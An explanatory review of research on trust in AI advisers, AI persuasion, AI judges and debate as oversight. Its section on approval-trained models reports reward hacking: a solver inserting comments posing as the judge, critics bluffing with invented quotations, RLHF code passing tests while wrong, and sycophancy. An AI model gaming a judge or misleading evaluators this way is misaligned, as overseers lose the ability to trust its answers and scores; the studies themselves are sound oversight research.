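People usually consult the same AI system many times, so they might learn how far to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge. Participants then discussed five of these with an adviser before answering again. The adviser argued for an answer the researchers had chosen and was free to lie.

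In one experiment, the adviser was GPT-4.5, and it was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. The fifth was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often participants adopted that answer.

| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
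|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Participants got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so the adviser's record had no detectable influence on participants who got no feedback. Nearly half of them gave up a right answer they had been sure of to follow an adviser that had been wrong every time.

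With feedback, people learned quickly, but a good record made them easier to mislead. That isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a participant starts out considering every level of reliability equally likely. After seeing the adviser get four questions out of four right, she should expect it to be right 5/6 of the time. Many of the questions were misleading, and about 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If the adviser disagrees with such an answer, the odds that the adviser is right are

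(5/6 × 0.45) / (1/6 × 0.55)

or about 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. After four wrong answers, the same calculation gives 14%. The actual rates of 67% and 21% are not far from these, so participants with feedback gave the adviser's record roughly the weight it deserved.

People were easier to persuade when they were unsure. In two earlier experiments, participants had little confidence in their answer to the fifth question, and the adviser argued against that answer whether or not it was right. When the adviser had been wrong four times, participants who received feedback adopted its answer in 61% of cases. Without feedback, they did so in 89% of cases, about the same as for an adviser that had always been right.

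In one experiment, participants without feedback rated the adviser that was always right as making fewer errors than the one that was always wrong, but relied on both equally. They also resisted many of the false answers in the early conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Outside the laboratory, people often ask an AI system about things they don't know, and may find out much later, or never, whether it was right.

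A final experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave every participant feedback. GPT-5 persuaded people 90% of the time after four right answers, and 55% of the time after two right and two wrong. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, so a good record hardly helped them. This may be partly because they often explained right answers badly. When human advisers argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations. For example, one wrote that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". GPT-5 made false statements in about 5% of such conversations.

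### Why the estimates differ

The results below come from conversations in which the speaker could argue for either side. Costello and colleagues measured the average change in belief, while Jones and colleagues measured how many people switched from the other answer to the adviser's. The sizes of the advantages they found therefore aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Speaker and listeners | For the true side | For the false side | Truth advantage |
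|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | GPT-4o without safeguards, unsure listeners | 12.1 points | 13.6 points | −1.5 |
| Costello and colleagues | GPT-4o told to be accurate, unsure listeners | 11.0 points | 4.6 points | 6.4 |
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-4.5, unsure listeners with feedback | 76% | 82% | −6 |
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-5, mostly confident listeners with feedback | 78% | 63% | 15 |
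| Jones and colleagues | Human advisers, mostly confident listeners with feedback | 65% | 33% | 32 |

Both negative values could be due to chance. GPT-5's 15 points are of borderline statistical significance, and so few people took part that the gap between GPT-5 and the human advisers isn't statistically reliable either. But human speakers also had a larger truth advantage in the quiz, which makes it more likely that the gap is real.

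Permission to lie explains much of the difference between the two rows for GPT-4o. Inventing evidence helps a speaker who is defending a falsehood more than one who has real evidence to offer. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which the model would have argued for either side, the accurate model's truth advantage was about 3 points, only just distinguishable from zero. The rest of the 6.4 points came from conversations in which it wouldn't promote the theory. For a developer who wants a model to favour the truth, the model's refusal to defend falsehoods may therefore help as much as its accuracy when it does defend them.

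The listener's prior knowledge seems to matter at least as much. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which people couldn't have told from an AI adviser's record whether it was right this time. They estimated a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the increase came from people whose first answer was right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the chance that a false argument would persuade them fell from 82% to 60%. For people whose first answer was wrong, the chance that a true argument would persuade them fell only from 83% to 77%.

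The people who were confidently right probably knew something that helped them see what was wrong with the argument, because if confidence only made people stubborn, it would have protected right and wrong answers equally. This fits Socrates's point that an orator is more persuasive than a doctor only in front of an ignorant audience. It would also explain why Costello and colleagues found so little advantage for truth, since they deliberately chose theories that participants were unsure about.

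The persuasive advantage of true answers also seems to require a conversation. When participants saw only a message that claimed a particular answer was correct, true answers persuaded them no more often than false ones. In a conversation, people can ask questions and see whether the speaker can answer them.

Some false answers are hard to defend under questioning. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days would be half its final size. The answer is day 9, because it doubles on the last day. GPT models that had to argue for day 5 gave up their position in 54% of conversations, but on 11 of the 30 questions they never gave up. Trouche and colleagues found a truth advantage of 38 points with the puzzle about Paul and Linda, where a reader can check the whole argument in two lines. A listener can check much less of a claim about what a government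 secretly did.

These surrenders make the advantage of true answers hard to interpret. In the pooled conversations, AI advisers persuaded people 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. Without the few conversations in which the adviser gave up, the difference is no longer statistically reliable. But leaving them out may understate the advantage, because an adviser is most likely to give up when the listener has understood why its answer is wrong.

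When humans argue, the measured advantage of true claims partly reflects their discomfort with lying. Human advisers who had to argue against their own original answer succeeded 74% of the time when their new position was true and 26% when it was false, a gap of 48 points. Advisers who argued for their original answer succeeded 56% and 43% of the time, a gap of 13 points. A large part of the overall 32-point advantage therefore seems to come from people who defended falsehoods badly because they didn't believe them. A language model has not shown this handicap, except when it refuses or gives up.

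An average can also hide how many people change their minds and by how much. In the first study of conspiracy theories, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, but only 7% did when the model argued for it. Promoting a theory made many people take it a little more seriously, while arguing against it led a smaller number to drop it almost completely. An experimenter who counted only large changes would find a clear advantage for truth in the same data. Part of the difference may come from the scale, though, because belief started at an average of 55 out of 100, which left room to fall by 55 points but rise by only 45.

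In the fourth study of conspiracy theories, participants also wrote a practice social media post and said how likely they would be to share it. After the models argued against the theory, the share of participants willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by only about 9 points, even though both models changed private beliefs more when promoting a theory than when arguing against it. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they believe privately.

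A listener can use the likelihood ratio to judge how much weight to give a convincing argument. GPT-5 persuaded people who had disagreed with it 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.24. If one of these people had given GPT-5's answer a 20% chance of being right, they should raise that to only about 24% after finding its argument convincing. The ratio for the human advisers was about 2, which would raise the 20% to 33%. Both figures assume that the speaker is equally likely to be defending either side, as in the experiment. Someone who asks an AI system an ordinary question is usually in a better position, because nobody has told it to defend a wrong answer.

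Jones and colleagues point out another problem with the results for AI speakers, which is that the true answer was also the one the model would have given if asked. The models may therefore have argued better for whatever they would have said anyway, true or not. If so, a model that is wrong about a question could be more persuasive when it argues for the false answer. The results for human advisers give some reason to doubt this, since advisers who had originally got a question wrong were no less successful in arguing for the true answer.

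## AI systems trained to win approval, and AI judges

In the experiments on AI persuaders, the experimenters told the model which side to defend. A model can also become good at defending wrong answers without being asked to, if developers train it to win the approval of a judge who sometimes approves wrong answers. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning the model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

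### How approval can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose out of every 100 answers a model gives, 60 are right, 30 are obviously wrong and 10 are wrong but convincing. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 95% of the convincing wrong ones. The judge can accept a convincing wrong answer slightly more often than a right one because the wrong answer can skip the awkward steps that make a real solution hard to follow. Each round of training makes the model give each kind of answer more or less often, in proportion to how often the judge accepted it. Real training is more complicated, but it also makes approved kinds of answer more common.

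| | Answers that are right | Answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 66.5% | 31% |
| After 2 rounds | 84% | 90% | 92% |
| After 10 rounds | 78% | 91% | 95% |
| After 33 rounds | 50% | 92.5% | 95% |

Training helps at first because it removes the obviously wrong answers. After that, nearly all the remaining wrong answers fool the judge, and they slowly replace the right ones. If the judge accepted convincing wrong answers exactly as often as right ones, accuracy would level off at about 86% instead of falling.

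The judge in this example never changes, but its approval soon stops being evidence that an answer is right. Before training, it is 2.9 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. After two rounds, it is slightly less likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. A developer who sees only the score would think training was still going well.

### Human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, provided an early demonstration with human judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training on people's judgments. Other researchers had used scoring rules designed to be easy to exploit, but Wen and colleagues used ordinary training methods and didn't set out to produce a misleading model. Before and after training the model, they compared people's judgments of its answers with the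 known right answers.

On a programming task, the trained model learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Training had removed the errors that people notice and left others in place, so the shortage of familiar errors was not the good sign it would normally be. Wen and colleagues also found that a method's success at detecting deliberately misleading models is a poor guide to whether it will detect models that became misleading by accident.

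In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Flattery needn't involve false claims, so this case shows a gap between approval and usefulness more than one between approval and truth.

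### An AI judge and a trained critic

Developers increasingly use AI judges instead of human ones because they are cheap and can score any kind of answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a stronger model trains against a weaker AI judge. The researchers trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They left the judge unchanged throughout. By itself, it could solve about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The stronger model started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

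For each problem, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided eight times whether the final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

The result looked much like the invented example. The reward kept rising, while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. (In the example it falls from 0.61 to about zero in two rounds.)

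The model had learned tricks such as using authoritative language, relying heavily on mathematical shortcuts and declaring some problems flawed. It also inserted comments written as if they came from the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. When the researchers used a weaker version of the judge, some solutions included the sentence "The judge is convinced." The solutions also got the standard judge to check less. Its written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though nobody had retrained it.

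Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, making the training a simple form of debate. The same model acted as solver and critic, writing a solution and then a criticism of it, and the judge read both. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so it was higher when the judge rejected the solution.

With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues admit that their calculation overstates its certainty, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't stop training at the best moment.

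### Critics who are trained to win

The critic is also trained on the judge's approval, so it can learn to mislead the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers had to limit its criticisms to 50 to 150 words, which left it less room to explain a subtle error. They think a trained critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

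Telling the critic to be honest made no difference. The researchers usually called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. It pointed out steps the solver really had skipped and also quibbled about the wording of the problems. Rewards also overrode the solver's instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore that instruction and reached roughly the same peak accuracy as usual.

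When the judge was weakened by having to answer in under fifty words without reasoning first, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, it used bold type, capital letters and accusations. That second round still made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. So a debate can improve the answers even when many of the debaters' arguments are bad, but Kenton and colleagues can't yet explain why.

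A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) was less encouraging. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy increased there too, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections and the reward hacking got worse. They suggest that the problems were too easy. The starting model could already solve most of them and judge most solutions correctly, so the experimenters had to limit how long it could reason. That may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different models and training methods. Kenton's critic exploited the judge as well, by bluffing when the judge was weak and by writing at length when there was no word limit.

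Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. One of Kenton and colleagues' smaller experiments suggests that recognizing the truth is easier than convincing a judge of it. They trained a critic using the right answers. It learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too erratic to learn from.

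Two simpler remedies failed. The first was to have the judge choose the better of two solutions, as developers usually do with human raters. The researchers hoped a correct solution would make an incorrect one easier to spot, but reward hacking came faster. The second was to make the solver write short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

The researchers also trained the model on only a fifth of the problems and tested it on new ones. Its skill at winning over the judge carried over better than its skill at mathematics. The researchers suggest that the judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems. If so, a model could learn habits from a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool, then use them everywhere.

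All of this comes from mathematics, where a judge can check the steps of a solution. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible reasoning on subjective questions, where developers most need a judge.

### Weaknesses that AI judges share with people

Some features that made claims and arguments seem true to people in the laboratory also affect language models. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes tests on models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. Like people, the models tended to call a syllogism valid if its conclusion was believable. They also tended to find the same syllogisms difficult as people did, even among syllogisms with the same validity and believability. But the larger models did better than most people on the Wason card task, and made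 different mistakes. These models are several generations old, so the results are good evidence that a language model can pick up belief bias from human writing, but poor evidence of how biased current AI judges are.

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models could convince each other of false claims, such as that a society of British artists used Thai as its official language. None succeeded even half the time when left to choose its own methods. Their success rates rose when the researchers told them to use specific psychological techniques, including repetition and making the claim easy to process. No technique worked best for every model and subject. The models were small or are now old, and a technique that works on both people and models may work on each for different reasons.

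Sources and confident wording influence models too. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 300 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven trial runs, this time adding a short note that named a wrong answer. Attributing the note to a professor or the session's organiser, instead of to another participant, raised the error rate by at least 10 points. So did writing "The answer is B" instead of "I think the answer is probably B". The professor and the organiser had almost the same effect.

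Adding an argument raised the error rate far more. The model got about 1% of these questions wrong without any note, and 67% wrong when the question followed a note that included a false but persuasive argument written by a stronger model. The participants in Jones and colleagues' study who got no feedback also gave up right answers they had been sure of, though somewhat less often.

This result comes from one model, which answered after only a few sentences of reasoning. Ni cites a study in which a note from a "verified source" changed 45% of the same model's correct answers but under 1% of the correct answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers who choose a judge for its accuracy on ordinary questions may therefore learn little about how easily a good argument will mislead it.

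Many people reject more invalid arguments when told to be strict, but also more valid ones. Some AI judges respond to instructions in a similar way. In *SLMJury*, the judges were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a solution matched it. Even so, the paper reports that a prompt to be lenient cut the accuracy of one small judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 87% to 77%, apparently because it began accepting wrong answers that looked like reasonable attempts. A prompt to be strict cut another small judge's accuracy from 88% to 76% by making it reject correct answers. A stronger judge, Qwen3-14B, hardly changed under either prompt when it gave quick verdicts.

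### Skilled advocates in hard legal cases

A judge should respond to good arguments, so being open to persuasion isn't a fault in itself. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studied how open language models are to persuasion, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges in each case had disagreed, so there was no accepted right answer. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 versions of the same or other models decided the cases after reading one argument from each side.

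Each advocate was equally likely to argue for either side, so it would win about half the time if skill made no difference. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the judge. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, because a better advocate can raise a point that the judge would have missed. Advocates did slightly better when they had a summary of the arguments made in the real case, which suggests that legal content had some influence.

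Human experts don't offer a clear standard here. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, about 10 more than if they had guessed. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate did. The AI judges may have been responding to something the graduates didn't consider important.

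The judges also differed in whether they favored the side that made more arguments, even though AI persuaded people in the experiments by making many claims. The side with more arguments won 59% of the time when one version of Qwen3-8B judged, but only 43% of the time when one version of Gemini 3 Pro did. An advocate who knows which model will judge the case could tailor their arguments to what that model tends to favor, and training an advocate on the model's approval would produce this tailoring automatically.

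### Weaknesses of their own

A language model acting as judge reads its instructions, the solution and the critic's objections as one continuous text, which may be why comments posing as the judge worked so well in Kenton's experiment. A human judge might be swayed by a confident essay, but would hardly mistake a sentence in it for her own verdict. A fixed AI judge is also unusual because a model can try thousands of arguments on it and keep whatever works, while the judge's errors are never corrected.

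The position of a misleading note in a prompt also affects how much harm it does, and the effect depends on whether the note includes an argument. In Ni's experiment, a note that only named a wrong answer did more harm after the answer options (22% errors) than at the end of the model's general instructions (11%). When the note included a false argument, it did the most harm before the question (67%) and the least after the options (40%). Both patterns held when the prompts were written differently.

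Suttle and Lillis reversed the order in which the two sides appeared, which should not affect who wins. The reversal changed 11% of verdicts for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% for GPT-5-nano, a small model that they had set to do little reasoning. Part of this is inconsistency between runs. When Gemini repeatedly decided the same cases without arguments, it gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree in up to 15% of cases with no change of order. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives at most 6%, but reversing the sides changed 18% of its verdicts.

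GPT-5-nano reversed its verdict 82% of the time when given an argument only for the side it had originally decided against. It had seemed the hardest judge to persuade because its verdicts depended least on which advocate was arguing. Apparently it couldn't tell which of two opposing arguments was better, so its verdicts were partly random. A developer who tested only whether skilled advocates could sway a judge might have chosen GPT-5-nano because it seemed independent.

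Seeing its own earlier answer can make a model either more or less likely to change it. When Ni showed Qwen its earlier reasoning and answer, Qwen kept more of its right answers after a misleading note but corrected far fewer of its wrong ones. A note that simply gave the right answer fixed 80% of Qwen's errors without the earlier text and 23% with it. Presenting the text as another participant's instead of Qwen's own made no difference, so the effect wasn't due to Qwen favoring its own work.

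Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite in the legal cases. It changed its verdict 11% of the time when given only an argument against the side it had previously favoured, and 55% of the time when the conversation also contained its earlier verdict and the argument came as a user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models acquire when they are trained to be helpful. If they are right, training on people's approval can make a model easier to convince when it later serves as a judge.

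## Experiments with opposing AI advocates

A judge who hears only one side can't tell how well its argument would hold up against a reply. Researchers have therefore tested whether judges answer more accurately when each side has an advocate. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single advocate defends an assigned answer that is correct half the time.

Consultancy in this form is a weak baseline for debate. A judge who believes everything the consultant says will be right exactly half the time, whereas a doctor giving ordinary advice is usually trying to answer correctly. Judges can therefore be more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but no more accurate than they would be with ordinary advice or even on their own. An experiment is more informative if it also measures what judges think before they hear any arguments.

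### The first experiments

Most of the early experiments used hard questions about a long text. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer them. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters who could read the text when the judge couldn't. Their judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, in which one person argues unopposed. Many of the errors in the consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). An opponent with the same text can quote what the consultant left out.

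In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Greater persuasiveness must therefore have helped advocates of true answers more than advocates of false ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who judged these debates were right up to 88% of the time.

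The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried tasks in which the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly on these tasks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the early gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking of arguments.

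### Judges who start with an opinion

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on 68 people in the United States who already had views about COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the advocates, with access to reference sources, and the participants could question them over three rounds.

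Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the consultancies. The consultant was more persuasive when it was right. Judges who disagreed with it switched to its answer 75% of the time when it was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong. But most judges had started with the right answer, so more judges could be misled than corrected. The consultant talked judges out of a right answer in 71 sessions and out of a wrong one in 62.

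Debate mainly helped people who were already right to stay right. Judges with mainstream beliefs went from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies, and their final accuracy was 15 points higher after debates. Sceptics improved in both arrangements, so the difference for them was only 5 points, which could be due to chance.

Judges were also less overconfident after debates than after consultancies. Their average error, measured as the squared difference between their stated belief and the truth, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, so even after a debate, the judges' stated confidence was only slightly better than that.

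Carro and colleagues used topics that few participants knew much about. Each participant chose between two statements, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it funded research into them and then decided they weren't viable. The researchers also balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

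The experiment had 507 participants across five versions. In the basic debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, too much to explain by chance. In the consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate result is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. The judges began below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers made sure many of them held false beliefs. If they had ignored the debate and guessed, their accuracy would still have risen by about 9 points. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates and 53 ended up right, which gives a range of roughly 47% to 68% once sampling error is included. The final 9-point lead over the consultancy could also be chance in groups of this size.

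More confident judges were right more often, though. Across the debates and group discussions, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those from judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. The researchers also asked some participants about a different claim on the same subject as the debate they had read. They were right 58.4% of the time, so the benefit may carry over to related questions, but that result too could be due to chance.

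### Rhetorical devices in a debate

Judges may respond to how advocates argue, even when an opponent can expose false claims. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tests this with four detective stories. In each debate, one AI advocate accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could use any fact from the story but could not invent new ones. The 369 judges read only the debate and earned a bonus for picking the advocate who had accused the culprit.

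The researchers started with a plain debate for each story, then rewrote one advocate's arguments to use one of four devices: anchoring (tying everything back to the facts stated at the start), logical fallacies, jargon or added length. The advocate with the device sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect.

On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. An advocate who would win half the time when neither side used a device would therefore win about 59% of debates when using one and about 41% when the opponent used one.

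| Device | Shift towards the side using it |
|---|---|
| Added length | 11.1 points |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points |
| Jargon | 7.2 points |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points |

None of the four shifts was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance, so the evidence applies only to the devices as a group.

Two features of the design may exaggerate the devices' power. The researchers tried each rewritten debate on six AI judges, and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the side with the device and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. This selects for arguments that are more convincing for any reason, including ones unrelated to the device. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges who preferred them weren't responding to length alone.

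The other problem is that the opponent never got to answer the rewritten arguments. Its speeches stayed as they were in the plain debate, so it couldn't point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent does these things. The experiment therefore shows that having an opponent doesn't make judges immune to style, but it doesn't show how well a rhetorical device would work if the opponent objected to it.

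Only 30% of judges correctly said afterwards which side had used a device. They were less likely than the other judges to have chosen that side (48% compared with 63%). Noticing the device may have put them on guard, but the researchers asked only after the verdict, and people may be more willing to call an argument biased once they have rejected it. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence reached the right verdict 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, although this may only mean that more careful readers notice physical evidence.

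Speaking order seemed to matter more than any device. Judges were right 63% of the time when the advocate accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that advocate spoke second. But the order was fixed for each story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder. The figures average about 52%, so judges did little better than guess. The researchers had made the task difficult by having the other advocate accuse the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had blamed most often.

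The two experiments are compatible because they measure different things. Carro and colleagues measured how far a debate moved people from their first opinions, and the detective experiment measured how far a change of style moved verdicts within a debate. Suppose that a plain debate raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, and that a device shifts verdicts by 8.6 points toward the advocate who uses it. If only the advocate for the false answer uses it, accuracy falls to about 51%, which removes nearly all the benefit of the debate. If both advocates use devices equally well, the effects may cancel and leave accuracy at 60%. With only one advocate, there is no opposing style to cancel the effect. No debate in the detective experiment had devices on both sides, so the cancelling is a guess.

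### What AI judges do with a critic

Developers who want to use debate at scale will often need an AI judge, and these have gained less consistently than people. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same debates, with these results:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
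| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for the small Gemma model were statistically reliable. Most of these judges had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate, and the advocate for the false answer could persuade them to abandon a correct one. When the researchers instructed some judges to begin with a false belief, so that average accuracy started near 50%, debate reliably helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Claude Sonnet 4. However, a model instructed to act as a mistaken person may not change its mind the way a mistaken person would.

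Elasky and colleagues studied a form of debate in which no model has to defend an answer it judges wrong. One model solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. In the comparison arrangement, the solver defends its solution without a critic. This is much closer to ordinary advice than an arrangement in which a consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time.

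The researchers used 976 programming problems, 120 visual logic puzzles, and five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. They scored the judges using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings, although one gain shrank to 7 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

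Where the critic helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions but rejected about as many right ones as before, so they had become better at telling right from wrong rather than just stricter. Hearing only the solver's defence had made them more likely to approve both right and wrong solutions. The critics approved wrong solutions more often than they invented faults in right ones, so a judge who followed them seldom rejected right solutions.

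The two pairings that didn't benefit differed from the others in two ways. Their critics were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so they had nothing to add. Their judges also stopped checking once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers examined, the judge gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of those made without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those made with one. Instead, it summarized what the critic had said. The judges that benefited went on checking, for example by tracing what a program would do with an input that the critic said would break it. Five pairings are too few to show which difference mattered more.

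Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Removing the replies changed no more than 6% of verdicts in the pairings that benefited, and made the judges neither more nor less accurate. Letting a solver reply did help a weak judge in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, but there both sides were learning from the verdicts. On the programming problems, a second independent solver defending its own solution didn't help as much as a critic looking for faults.

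### When opposition makes things worse

A debate can also confuse a judge who can't follow it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 expert-level questions where two AI advisers disagreed without being told to, and exactly one of them was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, could answer only about 20% of these questions without help.

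After a five-turn debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time on average, no better than tossing a coin between the advisers' two answers. Their accuracy was 57.0% when the advisers explained their answers without replying to each other, and 62.1% when the advisers looked for the point on which they really disagreed and were free to change their minds.

The last arrangement hardly uses a judge, because the advisers nearly always reached agreement and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in all but 2 of 607 cases. The better adviser in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, so a judge who always followed that adviser would have done slightly better than any of these arrangements. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are honest. An adviser who wanted the judge to believe something false would have no reason to give in, and an honest partner might give in instead.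 With stronger judges, debate beat collaboration by 3 to 4 points, probably because these judges could learn something from the disagreement.

### What the successful debates had in common

Debate helped when the advocates had information or skills that the judge lacked. In the early experiments they had a text the judge couldn't read, and in Rahman's they had a set of sources on COVID-19. Elasky's successful critics saw the same problem and solution as the judge but were better at finding faults. Carro's human judges knew little about the subjects, while the AI judges that already knew most of the answers had less to gain.

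The judge also has to be able to use the advocates' arguments. Jiang's advisers knew far more than the judges, but their debates were about graduate-level science that the judges couldn't follow. According to Carro and colleagues, the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, and also when judge and debaters were the same model. This suggests that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat stronger than the judge. It's hard to tell whether human judges meet that condition, since the gap between an ordinary reader and Claude Opus 4.5 is presumably wide, but Carro's debaters wrote at most 100 words at a time about facts that anyone could understand.

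The advocates were also evenly matched in the three recent experiments that found gains, because copies of the same model argued both sides. In Suttle and Lillis's legal cases, by contrast, the strongest advocate usually beat the weakest. A weak opponent may miss the flaw in a false argument or explain it so badly that the judge ignores it. The positive results are therefore weak evidence about debates between a highly capable system and a less capable one, such as when a developer uses an older model to check a newer one.

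### More than one judge

Several judges might correct one another's mistakes. To test this, Carro and colleagues grouped the individual verdicts people gave in their experiments and worked out what a vote would have decided. Individual verdicts were right 61% of the time, and a simple majority was right 62.5% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%, the highest accuracy for people in the study. Voting therefore added only 1 to 4 points.

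Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% after groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes about the debate they had read. Unlike someone who has solved the Wason card task, a group member who had picked the true statement about supersonic aircraft probably had no proof to show the others.

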